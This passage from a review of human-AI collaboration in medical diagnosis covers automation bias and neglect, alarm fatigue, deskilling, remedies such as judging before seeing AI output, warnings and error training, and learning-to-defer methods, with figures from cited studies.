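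The effect on a whole programme also depends on how much the classifier's marks help readers detect the cancers it finds. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of cancers and readers' sensitivity for those cancers falls by 32 percentage points, as in this experiment. Readers then miss an additional 3.2% of all cancers. The programme still detects more cancers overall if the marks raise sensitivity for the other 90% by more than 3.6 points.

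False alarms had the opposite effect. On 14 mammograms of healthy women that the system had marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The scores shown with the marks may explain part of this. The system displayed any region that scored at least 10 out of 100, and a radiologist may find a score of 10 reassuring, although the researchers counted such marks as false alarms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with three marks, two scoring 35 and one scoring 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked a region for recall without AI, but only two did so with it.

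The order of the experiment could also explain the results. Every reader worked without AI first. If readers became less willing to recall women in the second round for any reason, sensitivity would have fallen and specificity would have risen, as observed.

Eye tracking suggests how the absence of an AI mark could affect a reader's search. On cancers that the system missed, readers looked at slightly fewer points per second with AI (0.44) than without it (0.47). *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports that radiologists with AI support spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and detected cancer more accurately. Concentrating on marked regions is efficient when the marks are right, but leaves less time to find a tumour elsewhere.

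People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes Wolfe, a Harvard professor of ophthalmology and radiology, who describes this effect and puts the prevalence of cancer in North American screening at about 0.4%. Part of the effect could come from a reasonable attempt to make few errors. In the earlier blood-test example, the rule that made the fewest errors missed 95% of the ill when only 0.5% of people were ill. A screening reader who almost never finds a cancer may likewise demand stronger evidence before reporting one.

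Vigilance, or sustained attention, can also fail. Sánchez notes that it declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads. A tired reader may never look at a tumour, whereas a reader who demands stronger evidence may see it and dismiss it.

Both problems are worse for someone who checks a good classifier, because its misses are much rarer than the disease. In the screening example, a radiologist who read 5,000 unflagged mammograms a year would see two or three cancers that the classifier had missed. Halving the miss rate would reduce this to about one a year, giving the radiologist even less practice at finding them.

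*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites research in which accurate computer marks reduced the low-prevalence effect but inaccurate ones led people to miss more cancers.

### Ignoring alarms

When most alarms are false, people may stop responding to them, a problem called alarm fatigue. In the screening example, about 90% of flags are wrong. A radiologist who dismissed every flag without looking would be right about most of them but would miss all 45 flagged cancers. Skipping one flag in ten at random would miss four or five cancers, about as many as the classifier misses.

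Epic's first sepsis model created similar conditions because it produced many false alerts. Sánchez points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot judge how well a model performs across a population. They would notice the false alerts more easily than the sepsis cases the model missed.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) uses hospital records to study 117,063 scans that 389 radiologists at one health system read for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. A classifier moved scans with a suspected clot to the top of the queue and displayed an orange alert. Radiologists agreed with the classifier in 84% of cases when it flagged a clot and 97% when it did not. This could mean that they trusted the classifier more when it did not flag a clot, but its flags may also have been wrong more often than its negative results.

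Some radiologists rejected half of the flags, and others accepted nearly all. Agreement was highest, at 91%, among radiologists who hovered the cursor over about a quarter of the alerts for a closer look. It was 81% both among those who hovered over only 8% of alerts and among those who hovered over 45%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the 8% group bypassed the alerts, while the 45% group checked them carefully. A hospital that counted only rejected flags could not tell alarm fatigue from careful reading.

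### Giving the classifier too little weight

People can also underuse a classifier that displays probabilities instead of raising alarms. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from a set of 324 patients. The radiologists estimated the probability of each abnormality, sometimes with a classifier's estimates, sometimes with the patient's clinical history, and sometimes with both or neither.

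The classifier was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but its predictions did not improve their average performance, while clinical history did. The radiologists did take the predictions into account, since their estimates moved towards them. The predictions made the radiologists more accurate when the classifier was highly confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. They also improved accuracy when the radiologists were unsure and reduced it when they were confident.

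Agarwal and colleagues describe how a radiologist combines the two sources with an equation:

log(final odds of disease) = b × (classifier's evidence) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own information)

In this model, a reader gives weight b to the classifier's evidence, a log-likelihood ratio, and weight d to their own information. The ideal reader has b = d = 1 and counts only what the classifier adds to their own information. Automation neglect means giving the classifier too little relative weight (b < d), and automation bias means giving it too much (b > d). The radiologists showed automation neglect, which corresponds to low trust in the model described earlier. They also showed correlation neglect, treating the classifier's evidence as independent of their own although both came from the same X-ray.

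One person can therefore give a classifier too little weight in one case and too much in another. In the earlier example, two pieces of evidence each favoured disease by 4 to 1. The correct probability of disease was 94% if they were independent and 80% if the classifier's output added nothing to what the radiologist knew. A radiologist with b = 0.5 and d = 1 doubles the odds to 8 to 1, or 89%, in both cases, which is too low in the first and too high in the second. Agarwal and colleagues show that automation neglect alone would never make the classifier's help harmful, but treating dependent evidence as independent can.

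The radiologists had good reason to trust the classifier. Before starting, they saw 50 examples of its output and figures on its performance, and only 16% later said it was inaccurate. A limitation is that the study measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five specialists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which studied how people use AI recommendations, also found automation neglect.

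### Why people rely too much and too little

The experiments by Dratsch and Agarwal appear to contradict each other because they measured different things. Dratsch and colleagues compared cases with correct and wrong suggestions, while Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to predictions in general. Suppose that a doctor and a classifier disagree about 100 patients and the classifier is right in 80 of those cases. If the doctor follows it half the time, without being able to tell when it is right, the doctor wrongly follows it 10 times and wrongly rejects it 40 times. An experiment that looked only at the classifier's 20 errors would find that the doctor followed half of them, which looks like over-reliance, even though the doctor would make 20 errors instead of 50 by always following the classifier.

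Anyone who uses advice they cannot check perfectly will follow some bad advice. To show that someone relies on advice too much, an experiment also has to count the good advice that the person rejects.

Reliance also depends on how much people already know. According to Zewe, the users in the MIT study who deferred most to the AI were the least accurate without it. Someone with no firm opinion has little reason to reject a suggestion, while a confident expert may discount a correct one. The form of the output may matter too, since the radiologists in Dratsch's study could copy the suggested category, whereas those in Agarwal's had to combine a probability with their own estimate.

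### Working without the classifier again

Regular use of a classifier may affect how well people work without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), whose study Sánchez reviews, investigated this in colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that points out possible growths during the examination. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with colonoscopies done without AI in the three months after. The same 19 experienced doctors performed all 1,443 examinations.

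The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). That interval matches a calculation that treats every examination as independent, so the true uncertainty is larger if some of the 19 doctors changed much more than others.

The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the decline. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but Sánchez notes that time trends, seasonal variation or a different mix of patients could still explain it. A comparison with centres that had not introduced AI would help rule out changes that affected all centres in those months. The study also does not show whether the decline lasted. Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 and found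 no other study with direct evidence of lost skill.

In two randomised trials that Sánchez cites, AI raised the detection rate by about 9 and 14 percentage points while doctors were using it, so the decline, even if real, does not mean that patients are worse off when the AI is on. Lost skill would matter when the system was unavailable, and it would make doctors less able to find growths that the system missed.

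### When wrong suggestions are rare

Wrong suggestions are far more common in these experiments than in practice. They made up 30% of the suggestions in the main part of Dratsch's study and 47% of the cases in Taib's, whereas the classifier in the screening example is wrong about 4% of people. If Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists reacted to right and wrong suggestions as they did in the study, but only 4% were wrong, they would rate 77% of mammograms correctly instead of 62%. Wrong suggestions would do much less harm in total, although each one would be just as dangerous.

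People may respond to errors differently at work than in experiments. Frequent errors in an experiment can make participants wary, so the results may understate how readily someone follows a wrong suggestion after hundreds of correct ones. Hall quotes Clauser, a Vienna radiologist, who warns that even experienced radiologists used to a good system might overlook a change in its performance after a software update. But experiments may also overstate how readily people follow wrong suggestions, because no patient is at risk and participants may take less care than they would at work.

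Field data cover longer periods than experiments do, but it is often unclear which of the classifier's suggestions were wrong. In a study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, radiologists rejected 30% of a classifier's flags for pulmonary embolism in the first year after its introduction, but only 12% by the second year. The researchers cannot tell whether the radiologists had learned that the flags were usually right or had developed automation bias.

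Whether radiologists were right to reject 12% of the classifier's flags depends on how many of the flags were wrong. Suppose 15% of the scans showed a clot and the classifier's sensitivity was 88%. If its specificity was 98%, about 11% of its flags would be wrong, and a 12% rejection rate would be about right. If its specificity was 86%, the average in a meta-analysis cited by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 47% of its flags would be wrong, and radiologists who rejected only 12% would be accepting most of the false alarms.

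## Reading order, warnings and training as remedies

A hospital that cannot remove a classifier's errors can try to change how staff respond to them by adjusting when they see the output, what they know about it and how it looks on the screen. These changes cost little compared with building a better classifier. A fair test of them, like a fair test of over-reliance, has to include cases that the classifier gets right.

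### Judging before seeing the output

Cognitive forcing means making people think a case through before they accept a machine's answer, for example by having them record their own judgment first. Recording a judgment first should reduce anchoring, because their first impression comes from the case and not from the machine's answer. It also gives them their own answer to compare with the machine's.

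*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 experienced physicians. Each of the 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard each sound. The other half first gave their own answer and their confidence in it, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

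The researchers edited the recommendations by hand to imitate a failing system. They told all participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. Its actual accuracy was 90% for the first ten sounds, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block of ten sounds to 58% in the last. In the first block, they did worse than the AI alone. In the other three blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than the judge-first group had done before seeing its recommendations. The judge-first group's unaided accuracy did not change significantly between blocks, so harder sounds do not explain the decline.

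In the last block, anyone who switched to the AI's answer gave up a correct one. Judging first did not prevent this. Participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted the opposite. The gap is only about one sound in ten, and a 95% confidence interval for it, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from about −2 to 27 percentage points. This is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it makes a large benefit in that block unlikely.

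Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed a decline. People who judge each sound before seeing the AI's answer should notice a decline more easily, because they can see how often the AI disagrees with them. Someone who judges 80% of the sounds correctly, and whose errors are independent of the AI's, would disagree with it on average on 2.6 of the first ten sounds, 4.4 of the next ten, 5 of the third ten and 8 of the last ten.

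But participants could not tell from a disagreement alone whether they or the AI was wrong, and they may have blamed themselves. In the judge-first group, participants' confidence in their unaided answers had dropped by the third block, although those answers were no less accurate. Their trust in the AI did not clearly drop until the fourth block. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led people to doubt their own judgment instead of the AI.

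The experiment was also far from clinical practice. Participants had no patient to examine and no vital signs, and nearly half had no professional experience, although accounting for experience did not change the results. The AI's accuracy always fell in the same order, so fatigue or practice may have affected the results. The last block combined the wrong recommendations with the mismatched pictures, so their effects cannot be separated. Real faults may also be subtler or intermittent.

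Judging first worked much better in an experiment outside medicine. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026), student teachers at a Chinese university responded to 12 classroom scenarios. For each scenario, they chose a teaching plan and a reason for it, and an answer counted as correct only if both matched an expert panel's choices. Half of the AI's recommendations were deliberately misleading.

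| Order | Correct, advice misleading | Correct, advice sound |
|---|---|---|
| Judged first | 53.5% | 65.2% |
| Saw advice first | 37.3% | 66.2% |

When the advice was misleading, students who saw it before judging did worse than a group without AI, while those who judged first did about as well as that group. One possible reason the two experiments' results differ is that a student teacher can check bad advice against the written facts of the scenario, whereas a doctor who is unsure about a faint murmur may still be unsure after replaying it. Neither experiment tested this explanation, and Yan did not preregister the analysis.

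The benefit also depends on how often the advice is wrong. In Yan's experiment, judging first gained 16.2 percentage points when the advice was misleading and lost 1.0 when it was sound. Taken at face value, it would raise overall accuracy only if more than about 6% of the advice was wrong:

1.0 / (1.0 + 16.2) = 0.058

The classifier in the earlier screening example is wrong about 4% of people. The one-point loss could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a loss of about 12 points, so the effect of judging first when the classifier is very accurate remains unknown.

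Other medical studies suggest that making an initial judgment before seeing the AI's suggestion gives partial protection against wrong suggestions. It reduced the harm from them in the dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, students who judged first still lost 3.4 points on images that showed disease, although they gained 4.4 points overall from the feedback. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* reports that clinicians rarely abandoned a correct initial answer after seeing the AI's suggestions for complex kidney cases.

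Recording a judgment before seeing the classifier's output takes extra time. But Schlicker and colleagues note that it might help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, which could justify it even without a gain in accuracy.

### Warnings about possible errors

A warning is meant to make people check the machine's answers more carefully. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in three experiments with 616 lay people in total. Participants diagnosed a fictitious disease from pictures of tissue by judging whether most cells were dark or light. A simulated AI labelled 60 pictures and got ten wrong, all with the same mix of cells. The table shows how often participants misclassified those ten pictures.

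| Experiment and message | With message | Without message |
|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% of the recommendations are wrong" | 13% | 29% |
| 1: "80% of the recommendations are correct" | 20% | 29% |
| 2: AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 30% |
| 3: same message as in experiment 2 | 32% | 35% |

In the first experiment, stating the error rate reduced mistakes compared with saying nothing, but the difference was significant only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising errors over accuracy, although a direct comparison found no significant difference between the two wordings.

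The general warning reduced errors in the second experiment but made almost no difference in the third, which used nearly the same procedure. Across the two experiments combined, the error rate was 24% with the warning and 32% without it. In the third experiment, people who had no AI misclassified only 4% of these pictures. Even with a warning, the AI's errors therefore caused many mistakes that people would not have made alone.

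Participants then classified more pictures with the AI switched off. In the third experiment, those who had been warned misclassified 15% of the pictures with the troublesome mix, while those who had not been warned misclassified 24% and those who had never used the AI misclassified 6%. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning helped people avoid repeating the AI's mistakes on their own. The evidence is weak, because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly.

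People followed the AI even though they knew it could be wrong. In the third experiment, most participants said they had noticed errors, and with or without a warning they put the error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. In the first experiment, the group that received no information estimated the error rate most accurately but also made the most mistakes. To use a machine's advice well, people need to recognize when it is wrong, and a warning about how often it errs doesn't help them do that.

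A radiologist has more at stake than these participants and might take a warning more seriously. But the participants' task was easy and the AI's errors followed a visible pattern, so those errors should have been easier to catch than a missed tumour.

Warnings can also make people distrust a good system. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment in which a warning about bias reduced trust in a model that was fair. In their own first experiment, however, information about errors did not affect participants' accuracy on pictures that the AI had labelled correctly. They also cite studies in which people who saw a system fail early on were less inclined to follow it later.

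### Confidence displays and explanations

Showing the classifier's confidence could help people see which cases need more care. Suppose a classifier makes 40 errors in 1,000 cases, and 32 of them are among the 100 cases in which it is least confident. A reader who knew this could concentrate on those 100, where about one answer in three is wrong. Only eight of the other 900 answers are wrong, but the display would make those eight look especially trustworthy.

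The evidence so far is discouraging. Showing users the system's confidence made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, and the radiologists whom Agarwal and colleagues studied did worse with uncertain predictions even though they could see the uncertainty.

Explanations are meant to help people accept good advice and reject bad advice by letting them check the machine's reasoning. In the melanoma experiment by Xu and colleagues, written explanations made correct predictions more helpful but wrong ones more harmful. *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors* covers the opposite problem, using 359 cases in which the physician disagreed with a correct AI diagnosis. The physician's final diagnosis was wrong in 170 of these cases with the AI's answer alone and in 160 with an explanation added, so explanations prevented only about one in 17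 of these errors.

The same reply reports that the best-performing physicians made 26 errors without AI support and 38 with it. If the researchers chose these physicians by their scores without AI, part of the increase could be due to chance, because people selected for an unusually good result tend to do less well the next time.

A system can also suggest what a doctor should find out next. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested a program that follows a conversation between doctor and patient, displays possible diagnoses with brief reasons, and suggests questions and physical examinations. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with a simulated patient, a language model that acted out deliberately difficult cases. A random draw determined whether the doctor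 had the program for each consultation.

Doctors could name up to three diagnoses. Their list included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with the copilot and 62.3% without it, a difference of 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). Doctors also listed the correct diagnosis first more often with the copilot, but that difference could be due to chance. Consultations took about 11% longer with the copilot.

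The copilot also ran in the background when doctors could not see it, so the researchers could count how often doctors made the same mistake independently. When the copilot's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 57% of consultations where the doctor could see the copilot and 40% where the doctor could not. Most of the agreement with wrong suggestions could therefore have occurred without the copilot. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 17 percentage points, with an interval from −2.7 to 36.8, which is consistent with both no over-reliance and a great deal of it.

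The copilot seemed to help most in the hardest quarter of cases, where accuracy was 44 points higher with it, and to do harm in the easiest quarter, where accuracy was 8 points lower. But the researchers measured difficulty by how often doctors failed without the copilot. A case that unaided doctors got wrong by bad luck therefore counts as hard and makes the copilot look more useful than it is. The unaided doctors also had no reference works. One of the three researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the copilot. The study did not separate the effect of the copilot's suggested questions from the effect of its suggested diagnoses.

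### Marking the region and keeping a record

A box around the suspicious region of an image is a simple form of explanation that shows readers where to look and could save their effort for the rest of the image. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested such boxes and whether keeping the AI's result in the patient's record makes a difference. The researchers expected that keeping it would make readers reluctant to contradict the AI, because anyone could later see that they had overruled it, though it might instead make them more careful.

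Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half the patients had lung cancer. The AI results were invented and included four missed cancers and eight false alarms. The table shows the radiologists' error rates for these 12 images.

| Session | Cancers missed | Healthy patients sent for a scan |
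|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept on record | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Readers made fewer errors when they believed the AI's result would be deleted, but only the difference in false alarms was significant. When the AI drew boxes on images it called abnormal, readers missed significantly fewer cancers, but the difference in false alarms was not significant. The AI had called the images with these cancers normal, so they had no box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other images saved readers effort, leaving more attention for images without one.

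These differences rest on very few readings. After excluding one radiologist who had seen through the cover story, the analysis had 20 readings of cancers the AI missed and 40 of its false alarms. The benefit of the box amounts to a difference of two or three readings, and that of deletion to about two. Every radiologist also did the session with boxes last, after reading the same images three times. With all three ways of presenting the AI's result, radiologists missed far more cancers on these images than they did without AI.

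The participants faced no legal consequences, so the study may understate how strongly a permanent record affects doctors at work. But a hospital that deleted results could no longer compare them with later diagnoses.

### Training on known errors

Training could supply what a general warning lacks, a description of the cases in which a particular classifier tends to fail. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures for deciding whether such a pattern is worth teaching:

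coverage = errors that fit the pattern / all errors

error ratio = errors that fit the pattern / correct answers that fit the pattern

In the Swiss mammography study described earlier, for example, the AI system missed 21 of 130 cancers, including 12 of the 35 imaged on Philips machines. Among cancers, the pattern "Philips image" has a coverage of 57% (12 of the 21 misses) and an error ratio of 0.52 (12 misses to 23 detections). Stringham and colleagues set their cutoff at 0.5, or one wrong answer in three, but note that in medicine a lower ratio may justify training. Radiologists could use this pattern, since they missed only two of those 35 cancers themselves.

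As models improve, there may be fewer error patterns to teach people. On a set of school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues found five types of problem that met the cutoff for the language model GPT-3.5, and these covered 38% of its errors. For the stronger GPT-4o they found only one type, which covered 11%. A person trained to distrust GPT-4o on that type would still be unprepared for the other 89% of its errors. Grouping the problems differently might reveal more patterns, but automatic methods for finding patterns gave mixed results.

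Stringham and colleagues report that, in an earlier test by Mozannar and colleagues, training improved people's accuracy with an image classifier but not with a language model that helped them answer exam questions. In Stringham and colleagues' own user study, training helped people predict when a language model would be wrong, but again did not improve the combined accuracy of person and model. Someone can correctly distrust an answer without knowing a better one. These experiments did not test clinicians reading scans, so the result with the image classifier is only a hopeful sign for radiology.

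Showing people examples of a classifier's past output may not be enough. Agarwal and colleagues gave their radiologists 50 such examples, and the classifier's predictions still did not help them on average. However, those examples were a general introduction and did not teach the radiologists about the classifier's specific weaknesses.

### Two standards for successful oversight

Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful human oversight: people with the machine do better than the machine alone, or they do no worse than people without it. The appropriate standard depends on the alternative to using both. If a hospital could let the classifier decide alone, it needs to know whether adding a doctor improves the result, but if it could do without the classifier, it needs to know whether its doctors are at least as accurate with it.

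In the model by Kong and colleagues, oversight fails the first of these standards in the automation region and the second in the impairment region. It meets both only in the complementarity region.

Three experiments give enough figures to apply both standards. The kidney figures come from the nephrology trial, which also cites the diagnostic trial by Everett and colleagues. The tissue figures are for participants who received the warning in Vicente and Matute's third experiment, and they cover all 60 pictures.

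| Experiment | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney cases | 37.2% | 77.1% | 57.5% |
| Everett and colleagues, two workflows | 75% | 90% | 85% and 82% |
| Tissue pictures, with warning | 97% | 83% | 94% |

In all three cases, people and AI together did better than the weaker of the two alone but worse than the stronger. The strong AI did better than the doctors who used it, while the lay people did better than the weak AI they used. A hospital could therefore make oversight look successful by comparing the joint result only with that of the weaker party.

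In the heart-sound experiment, judging first met neither standard consistently. Participants did worse than the AI while it was reliable and worse than their unaided answers once it became unreliable. In Yan's experiment, judging first met both. The student teachers averaged 59% with advice that was right half the time, and they did no worse than the group without AI even when the advice was misleading. The copilot met the second standard, but its users' accuracy could not be distinguished from the AI's alone. Bernstein and colleagues' main results cover only the images on which the AI was wrong. On those images, radiologists missed more cancers than they did unaided, however the AI's output was presented. The better accuracy after training on an image classifier's known errors is promising, but the published summary does not compare it with the classifier's own accuracy.

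## Deciding which cases go to the machine and which to a person

In the remedies above, a person and a classifier work on the same case. A hospital can instead divide the cases, letting the classifier decide some alone and passing the rest to a reader, which is called deferral. To divide them well, it has to estimate the expected loss, for each case, from using the classifier's answer and from asking a person.

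### From costs to thresholds

Suppose a missed cancer does 100 units of harm and a false alarm does 1. If a patient's probability of cancer is p, clearing her does 100p units of harm on average and flagging her does 1 − p. By the threshold formula given earlier, the classifier should flag every patient whose probability of cancer is above about 1%.

Now suppose that the hospital can also defer a case at a fixed total cost of 0.3 units, which covers both the reader's time and the reader's errors. The cheapest action then depends on the probability:

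| Probability of cancer | Cheapest action | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3% | Clear | 100p, less than 0.3 |
| 0.3% to 70% | Defer | 0.3 |
| Above 70% | Flag | 1 − p, less than 0.3 |

Suppose a miss costs M, a false alarm costs F and a deferral costs D, and let p be the probability that a case is positive. The classifier should clear the case if p < D/M, flag it if p > 1 − D/F, and defer it otherwise. In this example, deferral would never be worthwhile if it cost more than 0.99 units, because the expected cost of the better choice between clearing and flagging is never higher than that.

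Some of the patients the classifier clears will still have cancer. If it clears 10,000 people whose average probability of cancer is 0.1%, about ten of them will have it, and nobody will look at their images.

A fixed cost of deferral is also unrealistic, because a reader's misses matter more when the patient is more likely to be ill. The radiologist in the earlier example missed 20% of cancers and raised a false alarm for 2% of healthy people. If the reading itself costs 0.1 units, deferral costs

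0.1 + 100 × 0.2 × p + 0.02 × (1 − p)

At a probability of 1%, the expected loss from deferral is 0.32 units, close to the fixed figure. At 10% it is 2.1 units, compared with 0.9 for flagging the patient without a reader. The range in which deferral has the lowest expected loss shrinks from 0.3–70% to about 0.15–4.2%. A patient with a 5% risk is better sent for further tests before any radiologist has looked at her images, because this radiologist would wrongly dismiss one cancer in five, and each of those errors counts as much as 100 unnecessary tests. The calculation assumes that the radiologist's miss rate is the same at every score.

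### Chow's rule and where it fails

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, trace the idea of a classifier that can decline to answer to a 1970 paper by Chow. In the simplest version of Chow's rule, every error costs 1 and every rejection costs d. The classifier rejects an input when even its most probable class is not probable enough:

reject x if max_k P(k | x) < 1 − d

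With two classes and d = 0.3, the classifier rejects cases with probabilities between 30% and 70%. In the cancer example, the lower limit is 0.3% instead of 30% because a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. If the probabilities are right, no other rule leaves fewer errors among the accepted cases for the same number of rejections.

The rule can fail badly if the probabilities are poorly calibrated. Suppose an overconfident network squares the odds, so that a patient whose true odds of cancer are 1 to 20 receives odds of 1 to 400. The network clears her because its stated probability is only 0.25%. Her true probability is 4.8%, so clearing her has an expected loss of 4.8 units, 16 times the fixed loss for deferral. As with ADNEX, the ROC curve would not show the problem.

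Even with perfect probabilities, deferring to a reader may help little if the reader errs on the same cases as the classifier. The rule defers cases that are hard for the classifier, so the reader's average miss rate may not apply to them. In the earlier example of correlated errors, the radiologist missed 20% of all cancers but 80% of the hard ones. If all the deferred cases are hard, deferring at a probability of 1% has an expected loss of about 0.92 units, hardly less than the 0.99 units for flagging the patient without a reader.

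People who read X-rays may not notice when a case is too difficult for them. *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success* (the Israeli news site ynet, 2026) reports a study by the University of Haifa, the Technion and Rambam hospital in which professionals correctly diagnosed only about 37% of difficult X-rays but remained very confident.

### Learning to defer

Learning to defer is a family of methods that take the person's errors into account. They use a predictor, which is the classifier itself, and a router, which decides who answers. A typical procedure has five steps:

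1. Collect past cases with known outcomes and a reader's answer to each.
2. Train the predictor, or take an existing classifier and leave it unchanged.
3. For each past case, work out what the predictor's answer would have cost and what the reader's would have cost.
4. Train the router to choose the option with the lower expected cost, using only information that is available before anyone reads the case.
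5. On a separate set of cases, adjust the router's threshold until it defers as many cases as the readers can handle.

The loss for one case is

(1 − r) × cost of predictor's error + r × (cost of reading + cost of reader's error)

where r is 1 if the router defers and 0 if it does not. Because r jumps from 0 to 1, training in small steps cannot minimise this loss directly, so researchers replace it with a smooth approximation, or surrogate loss.

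Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of both chest and hand X-rays and is equally confident about both. A human reader is right on 95% of the chest images and 70% of the hand images. Chow's rule uses only the classifier's confidence, so it cannot distinguish the two types. If half the images are of each type and the human reads them all, accuracy is 82.5%. A router that has learned the reader's strengths defers only the chest images and reaches 87.5% with half as many readings.

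Training the predictor and router together lets the predictor specialize in cases that the reader handles badly. But hospitals often cannot change a commercial classifier, so much of the medical research trains only the router.

CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which a team led by Google researchers introduced in 2023, learns from past cases when to rely on a classifier and when to defer to clinicians. For each past case it needs only the classifier's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis, not the image. On mammograms from a British screening programme that uses two readers and arbitration, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% without missing more cancers, and clinicians' workload fell by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% at the same miss rate with three of the five commercial classifiers the team tested. The team calculated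 these results from stored cases, so they do not show how clinicians would behave if CoDoC chose their caseload.

### Deferral with guidance

A router can also control whether the human reader sees the classifier's output. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tests a router with three options: use the AI's output, defer to a reader who works alone, or defer to a reader who sees the AI's output. The University of Oxford team used Collab-CXR, a public set of 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI, and repeated the test on two larger datasets, CheXpert and VinDr-CXR. The table gives accuracy for the best version of each method.

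| Dataset | AI alone | Reader alone | Reader with AI | Ordinary deferral | Deferral with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collab-CXR | 92.0% | 91.9% | 92.3% | 92.0% | 97.5% |
| CheXpert | 91.0% | 90.2% | 90.1% | 95.0% | 98.8% |
| VinDr-CXR | 93.3% | 94.0% | 93.9% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

On Collab-CXR, deferral with guidance removed about two-thirds of the errors that readers made with AI, and the router deferred 38.2% of cases. Ordinary deferral was no more accurate than the AI alone. Sun and colleagues suspect that the router learned chance patterns because there were so few images.

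The most successful router did equally well when its only input was the name of the finding, such as an enlarged heart or a fracture. With only that input, the router amounts to a list of 14 findings with the best decision-maker for each, which a hospital could write on a sheet of paper. A router trained with the formal surrogate loss did worse than a plain network that estimated how likely each option was to be right.

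The study scored each finding on each X-ray separately, so the 38.2% workload figure presumably counts findings, not X-rays. If the router deferred the same five or so findings on every X-ray, a radiologist would still have to open every image.

Other features of the study limit what a hospital can learn from it. Sun and colleagues combined the radiologists' answers into a single composite reader, so the router could not learn what each radiologist was good at. They report only overall accuracy, which can look high when most findings are absent, and do not separate misses from false alarms. On the two larger datasets, they simulated both the AI and the AI-assisted readers by changing correct answers at random, and real errors may be much harder to predict. They describe their study as the first to test learning to defer on medical images with real readers' annotations, although CoDoC had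 already used clinicians' recorded opinions.

### An unusual mix of cases

Deferral changes the mix of cases that a person sees. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays. When the methods deferred about 10% of all images, they deferred 38% to 48% of those showing a collapsed lung, which left more than half of those images to the classifier alone. Collapsed lungs appeared in 3.2% of the training images. If they were equally common in the test images, they would appear in 12% to 15% of the images the person received.

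More frequent disease might help readers, since people tend to miss rare targets, but people can also make more errors when one type of case dominates the set. When Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 lay people to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth, participants classified 75% of the balanced set correctly and about 65% of the sets in which either type made up 90%. They recognised 72% of the smooth galaxies when half the pictures were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were.

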